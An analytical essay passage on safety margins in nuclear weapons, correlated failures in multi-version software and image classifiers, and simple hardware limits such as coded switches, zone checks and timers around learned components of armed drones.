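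The panel also had evidence that such estimates can be too optimistic. Faster computers had recently allowed three-dimensional simulations of how a detonation develops. These showed that for some warheads, which had not changed, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

Yearly tests are too few to confirm a one-in-a-billion probability. Sandia tests about 13 weapons of each type a year, which over two years gives 90% confidence of finding any defect that affects 10% of them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*. A defect in 1% of the weapons would escape 26 tests 77% of the time. The case that modern weapons are much safer than the Goldsboro bombs is strong because it depends on large physical margins, but there is less support for any particular probability.

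Sandia's engineers conceived strong and weak links in 1969, but the first weapon with the full system did not enter the stockpile until 1977, and only 52% of the stockpile had it at the start of 1990. If each of the other 48% had a 1 in 1,000 chance of detonating in an accident, the average over all weapons would have been about 1 in 2,100, however safe the weapons with the system were.

The delay occurred because retrofitting was expensive, the military gave priority to new weapons, and some officers feared that an extra safety switch could stop a weapon from working in a war. Experts had raised concerns about the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers, since 1974, but it stayed on alert aircraft until June 1990. The panel found no technical reason for further delay and recommended equipping every weapon. It also wanted independent "red teams" to challenge each design, with the burden of proof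 on those who called a weapon safe.

The one-in-a-billion figure mostly excludes human and procedural failures. Walske's limits cover component malfunctions before the pre-arm signal, so they do not cover a crew that sends the correct signal by mistake or without authority. Separate rules require measures against unauthorised use, but the 1968 limits do not include a figure for that risk. At a 2012 workshop that Weaver cites, participants worried less about warhead safety than about command and control, cost and new security threats.

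### What carries over to learned components

Brewer says engineers should be able to identify a safety feature's critical properties, analyse them, test them, reproduce them in manufacturing and verify them in the finished product. A capacitor that fails at 300°F can meet all five requirements. An image classifier has no single parameter that determines when it fails, as the melting point does for the capacitor, and retraining may change behaviour that was verified in an earlier version.

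An army might try to make up for this by requiring two classifiers to agree. If each mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, both will mislabel the same vehicle only 1 time in a million, provided their errors are independent. Knight and Leveson tested whether ordinary programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs.

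The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. Their published counts also show how much a second program would have helped:

| | Failure probability, on average |
|---|---|
| One program | 1 in 1,400 |
| Two programs failing together, if independent | 1 in 2.7 million |
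| Two programs failing together, as observed | 1 in 77,000 |

Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, which is useful but far less than the factor of about 1,900 expected if the programs failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and they do not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

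The opposite error is to infer independence because a test showed no joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might then claim a joint failure rate about 1,000 times too low.

Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make extra programs easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But models trained on similar code may well make the same mistakes, as the students did.

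Separately trained image classifiers can share a weakness too. The two networks that Shaya tested on radar images misidentified 77% and 83% of the vehicles in unfamiliar scenes, so they must have both been wrong about the same vehicle at least 60% of the time.

Two classifiers' errors can coincide this way even if all they share is that the same scenes are hard for both. Suppose each fails on 1% of familiar scenes and 80% of unfamiliar ones, independently within each group, and one scene in ten is unfamiliar. Each then fails on 8.9% of scenes overall, and both fail together on 6.4%, almost all of them unfamiliar. Multiplying the overall rates, as if the failures were independent, would give only 0.8%. An enemy can also deliberately create a common cause of failure.

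### Simple limits around a learned part

A more promising lesson from nuclear weapons is to leave the complicated part as it is and put a simple safeguard around it. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that did this with pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right, because each could switch to a safe state.

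An armed version of the drone could copy the strong link more directly. Its release circuit could include a switch that passes current only when the crew sends a coded signal, and the drone's computer would never store the code. A second switch could pass current only inside an approved zone, and a timer could cut power to the release mechanism when the mission ends. Engineers can test such parts far more thoroughly than a classifier, and perhaps prove the zone check correct.

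| Failure | Would these limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| The software orders a release that nobody authorised | Yes, if it has no other way to open the switch |
| The drone picks a target outside the zone | Yes, if its position reading is correct |
| The software keeps attacking after the mission | Yes, if the timer works |
| The classifier calls a bus a tank inside the zone, and the crew agrees | No |
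| The classifier misses a tank | No |
| An enemy falsifies the position signal | The zone switch would not, but the crew's switch still might |

Multiplying the probabilities is reasonable for the first row. If the software commands an unauthorised release on 1 mission in 1,000, and the switch independently fails 1 time in 1,000, an unauthorised release occurs on 1 mission in a million. This estimate no longer holds if a software update can reprogram the switch, or if one power surge can trigger both failures.

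The fourth row is different because the crew and the classifier look at the same image. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, and the crew mistakes 1 ordinary civilian vehicle in 100 for armour. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 civilian vehicle in 100,000. But if the crew also misjudges 30% of the vehicles that fooled the classifier, both are wrong about roughly 1 in 3,300. Using a separate source of information, such as a record of where friendly and civilian convoys are, would make the crew's check more independent than looking at the same image again.

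These limits all work by preventing an action, so they can provide safety only where doing nothing is safe. A nuclear weapon in a burning aircraft should do nothing, and a drone can usually hold its fire. An air-defence battery under attack has no such safe state, because a lock that stops it from shooting down a friendly aircraft may also stop it from shooting down an incoming missile. The army would still need to know how often the battery's software makes each kind of mistake.
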